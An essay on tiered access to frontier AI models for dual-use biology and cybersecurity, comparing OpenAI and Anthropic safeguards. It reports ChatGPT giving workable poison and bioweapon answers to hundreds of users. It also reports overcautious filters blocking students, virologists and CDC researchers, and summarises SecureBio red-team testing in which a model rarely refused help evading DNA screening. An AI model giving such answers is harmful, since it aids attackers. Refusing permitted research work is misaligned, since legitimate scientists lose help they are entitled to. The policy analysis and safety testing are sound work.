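The case for tiers begins with high-risk dual use, the middle of OpenAI's taxonomy, where the right answer depends on who is asking. A single rule works well enough for weaponization, which almost nobody should get help with, and for basic biology, which should be open to everyone. In its June 2026 action plan, OpenAI describes the tiered approach as safeguards "proportionate to the sensitivity of the work".

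In BioTIER, SecureBio independently reached a similar position, that only verified researchers should get answers to the middle set of questions. Access would depend on the topic as well as the person, so verified researchers could get answers about general virus engineering, for example, but not about ways to evade DNA screening. SecureBio hopes its taxonomy will contribute to a standard definition of high-risk biology. SecureBio does not specify who would verify the researchers.

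Tiers also give OpenAI more ways to respond to problems. If it learned that a certain kind of answer was more dangerous than it had thought, it could stop giving such answers to the public but keep giving them to vetted laboratories, or it could suspend one customer. With a single rule, the change would affect everyone, including people developing a vaccine.

Timing is another argument for tiered access. When it launched Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI wrote that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" the people who prevent and respond to biological threats. A single rule can't do this, because it gives defenders and attackers the same model at the same time.

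### The Wall Street Journal's report

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that it had given some of them workable answers. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. The requests followed an upgrade to the model in the summer of 2025.

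Pearl (2026) recounts in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the users' exchanges with ChatGPT and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Employees said the instructions were explained patiently and simply enough for a high-school student. Pearl infers that these were real users, not people hired to test the safeguards.

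The Journal also reported that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, even as executives warned staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. According to The Decoder, which does not explain the change, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. OpenAI has treated the later GPT-5.6 models as High.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It said it refers cases to the police when it judges the danger to be credible and real.

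No US law required it to report them, as CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) points out. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days.

"Hundreds" is a small share of ChatGPT's users, who numbered more than 900 million a week by June 2026. Five hundred people would be about one in 1.8 million. But the count includes only the people OpenAI knew about, and nobody has said how many of them were serious rather than curious.

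The report is evidence against the assumption that the public tier is safe, since these answers went to people nobody had vetted. It also indirectly supports tiered access. If executives were worried about blocking health researchers, and those researchers were using the same product as everyone else, the only way to help them was to make the model refuse less for everyone. A working programme for researchers would have removed the pressure to do that. However, the published accounts do not establish that the executives' warning caused any of the dangerous answers. The safeguards may have missed them.

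### Objections to tiers, and the replies

**Small and foreign laboratories are left out.** OpenAI's own *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) makes this argument, warning against letting only "a few companies and well-resourced labs" benefit from the best models. OpenAI has, in effect, responded by widening access. It opened GPT-Rosalind to organisations abroad in June and began to sponsor academic labs in October. This answers the objection fairly well for a small lab at an American university, but it does little for one in Brazil or Taiwan, which still needs an institutional agreement.

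**Restricting access can help OpenAI's sales.** OpenAI charges for GPT-Rosalind, and a strict public filter makes a less restricted model more attractive. It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive, but strict filters also cost OpenAI money. At least two of the scientists who complained on its forum were thinking of leaving, one of them for Claude. The executives' reported warning also suggests pressure for fewer refusals for everyone. OpenAI gives some labs and biodefence developers free access, which weakens the suspicion. It could weaken it further by charging the same price for a model with and without the extra permissions, so that it earned nothing from the restriction.

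**Tiered access can give OpenAI less reason to fix poor filters for everyone else**, because blocked scientists can apply for trusted access instead. Forum users and OpenAI's help bot have already answered complaints about blocks by recommending an application. But a company can improve its filters and offer trusted access at the same time. Anthropic reduced its public restrictions in August while it was building a programme for professionals. OpenAI's record is mixed, because GPT-6 Astra over-refuses less than GPT-5.5 but more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

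In the model above, strict vetting leaves about 950,000 of the million users on the public tier. The quality of the public filter therefore matters more for most people who ask about biology than anything OpenAI does for vetted customers.

**Blocked users move to rivals or to open-weight models**, which anyone can download and run. The researcher in Nigeria did this by turning to DeepSeek for help with a Lassa vaccine, and a malicious user could do the same. The most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions SecureBio asked. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, and concludes that the best safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are freely available.

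In a June guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist goes further and argues that, because of Chinese models, restrictions would delay access to the newest capabilities by less than a year. Pearl is a little less pessimistic and suggests that an uncensored version of today's most worrying models could be about two years away.

Even a few months could be useful if defenders used the better model in that time to build something, such as an improved screening system for DNA orders. OpenAI is betting on this in its action plan, but it has few finished results so far. The objection is also stronger against a strict single rule than against tiers, because both would push malicious users towards other models, but the single rule would also push out every working virologist.

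If attackers can always find another model, some of the protection has to come from outside the models. CybersecAsia reports that AI industry leaders have signed a letter asking Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening would stop a dangerous order no matter which model had helped design it.

More basically, the same biologist objects that the companies have not shown their models are dangerous enough to justify any of these safeguards. The companies publish scores from biosecurity tests but keep the questions and the models' answers private, so outsiders cannot judge whether a test measures real risk. The biologist examined one of Anthropic's public biology benchmarks and reported several mistakes, including a question about a "human organ" whose data came from mouse genes. That benchmark tests data analysis, however, and the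 biologist admits that the private tests may be fine. OpenAI and its rivals could let more outside biologists inspect the dangerous questions in confidence, since publishing them would be a bad idea.

### How Anthropic restricts biology

Anthropic started from a much stricter position, deliberately blocking almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its tests had shown that the model could significantly help a malicious user, and refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. The anonymous biologist complained that the restrictions covered undergraduate coursework and questions about one's own health.

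When Anthropic's classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, it sends the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, which answers if its own safeguards allow. For a scientist, this is probably better than ChatGPT withholding the text. Opus 5 also answered the question about saponin and human cells that a newer Claude model refused. But the user gets a weaker model where the work is hardest.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules used to train its classifier, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and then retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter passed biology questions to the weaker model about 85% less often. That is a large improvement for patients, students and doctors, but it doesn't measure how often the filter makes mistakes. If the old filter diverted 1,000 requests, the new one would divert about 150, and Anthropic did not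 disclose how many of those would be harmless. A large reduction was also relatively easy because the old filter was so strict.

The update did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 still handed over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. At that point, the virologist with the failing culture would at best have got an answer from Opus 5.

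Anthropic has also been building tiered access for life-science professionals. In late August, it said it was working with the US government on a programme that would let them use its most capable class of models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. The one-sentence description of this programme does not specify whether a scientist can apply without an employer.

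Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude also blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026). The article does not name the model or mention any exemption for the agency. The CDC would pass almost any vetting, so approving it before the outbreak would probably have prevented the problem. Any company that relies on tiers should approve such agencies in advance, because applying in the first week of an epidemic would be too late to help much.

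### Individual access in cybersecurity

Both companies also restrict help with hacking, another field where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, but they are more open to individuals there than in biology.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra is the first model the company has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to allow advanced security work by a small group of testers first, and then by more defenders through Daybreak Blue, its less restricted configuration. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, even some with no obvious connection to security.

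OpenAI evidently admits some individuals to the less restricted configuration, because it requires them to turn on Advanced Account Security first. But *Path to Astra* does not describe how OpenAI vets the people it admits, so it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI verifies their identity or work.

Anthropic says more explicitly that independent researchers, volunteer maintainers of open-source software and people who hunt for bugs for rewards can apply to its cybersecurity programme as individuals. It asks them for proof of identity, a description of their work and a statement about their own security controls. It aims to reply within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information. Individuals can get only the Defense level.

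| Programme | Who can get fuller help | Can individuals apply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Vetted organisations | No |
| Anthropic, biology | Life-science professionals | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Testers first, then users of Daybreak Blue | Apparently, with extra account security |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Organisations and individuals | Yes, for Defense access only |

There are reasons to be stricter in biology than in computer security. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but protecting a population against a new virus takes longer. Independent experts are also a normal part of computer security, while most work with dangerous pathogens takes place in institutions. Even so, much of biology is far less dangerous, and Anthropic's programme shows that a company can verify individuals without giving them everything it gives an organisation.

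### Which remedies would help?

Better public filters would help the most people, including those who never apply for vetted access. They need not weaken security if they still catch as much dangerous material. Most of the mistaken refusals in SecureBio's test were close to the boundary, so clearer definitions, such as those in Anthropic's rewritten rules, could remove many of them. But a more accurate filter would still block the vaccine company's corrected protocol, because OpenAI's policy restricts that answer for the public.

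Individual verification would reach scientists who have no institution to apply for them. OpenAI already checks whether academics have recent publications before it gives them free subscriptions. Within two weeks of opening that programme in July, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 researchers, and had to introduce a waiting list and a lottery. This shows there is demand, and a check for biology would be slower because it would have to be more careful. A check of credentials alone would tend to admit skilled people whatever their intentions, so OpenAI should also ask applicants what they are working on and have a colleague or supervisor confirm it.

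Limiting access by topic would make individual verification safer. A scientist approved for work on one weakened virus could get full answers about that virus, while the standard safeguards would still apply to everything else. A thief who took over the account would face the same limits. In the model, if topic limits cut the harm from each malicious user by 80%, the looser tier would have the same expected harm as strict vetting while serving twelve times as many people. The 80%, like the other numbers, is invented. The main difficulty is that biology doesn't divide neatly into topics. A method for growing one virus may work for a more dangerous one. OpenAI would have to keep such general methods out of the individual tier, which would exclude some of the help people want most.

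Appeals would cost little compared with the other changes. If the safeguards wrongly blocked 1% of a million biology users each week, and one in ten of those blocked appealed, there would be 1,000 appeals a week. At 15 minutes each, they would take 250 hours, or about six full-time reviewers. A company of OpenAI's size could afford this even if the true number were several times higher. Attackers could use appeals to learn where the boundary lies, so reviewers would sometimes have to withhold detailed reasons for their decisions. An appeal also couldn't help someone the policy blocks on purpose, unless it led to an offer of verified access.

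Published error rates would not directly unblock anyone, but they would let outsiders see whether the public filter was improving or whether OpenAI was relying on its access tiers to make up for the filter's errors. OpenAI has more or less promised this in its action plan, where it commits to evaluating its safeguards as well as its models' capabilities, and to sharing high-level findings where that creates no hazard. A good first figure to publish would be the share of harmless biology requests that its safeguards stop in ordinary use.

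Outside testing can also change a model before its public release. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, including a version without the external classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this version rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening, while the versions with full safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers. The assessment took less than three weeks. In the same period, OpenAI could ask outside biologists to test the release version with a few hundred ordinary laboratory questions, see which ones it wrongly refuses, and fix the worst refusals before launch.
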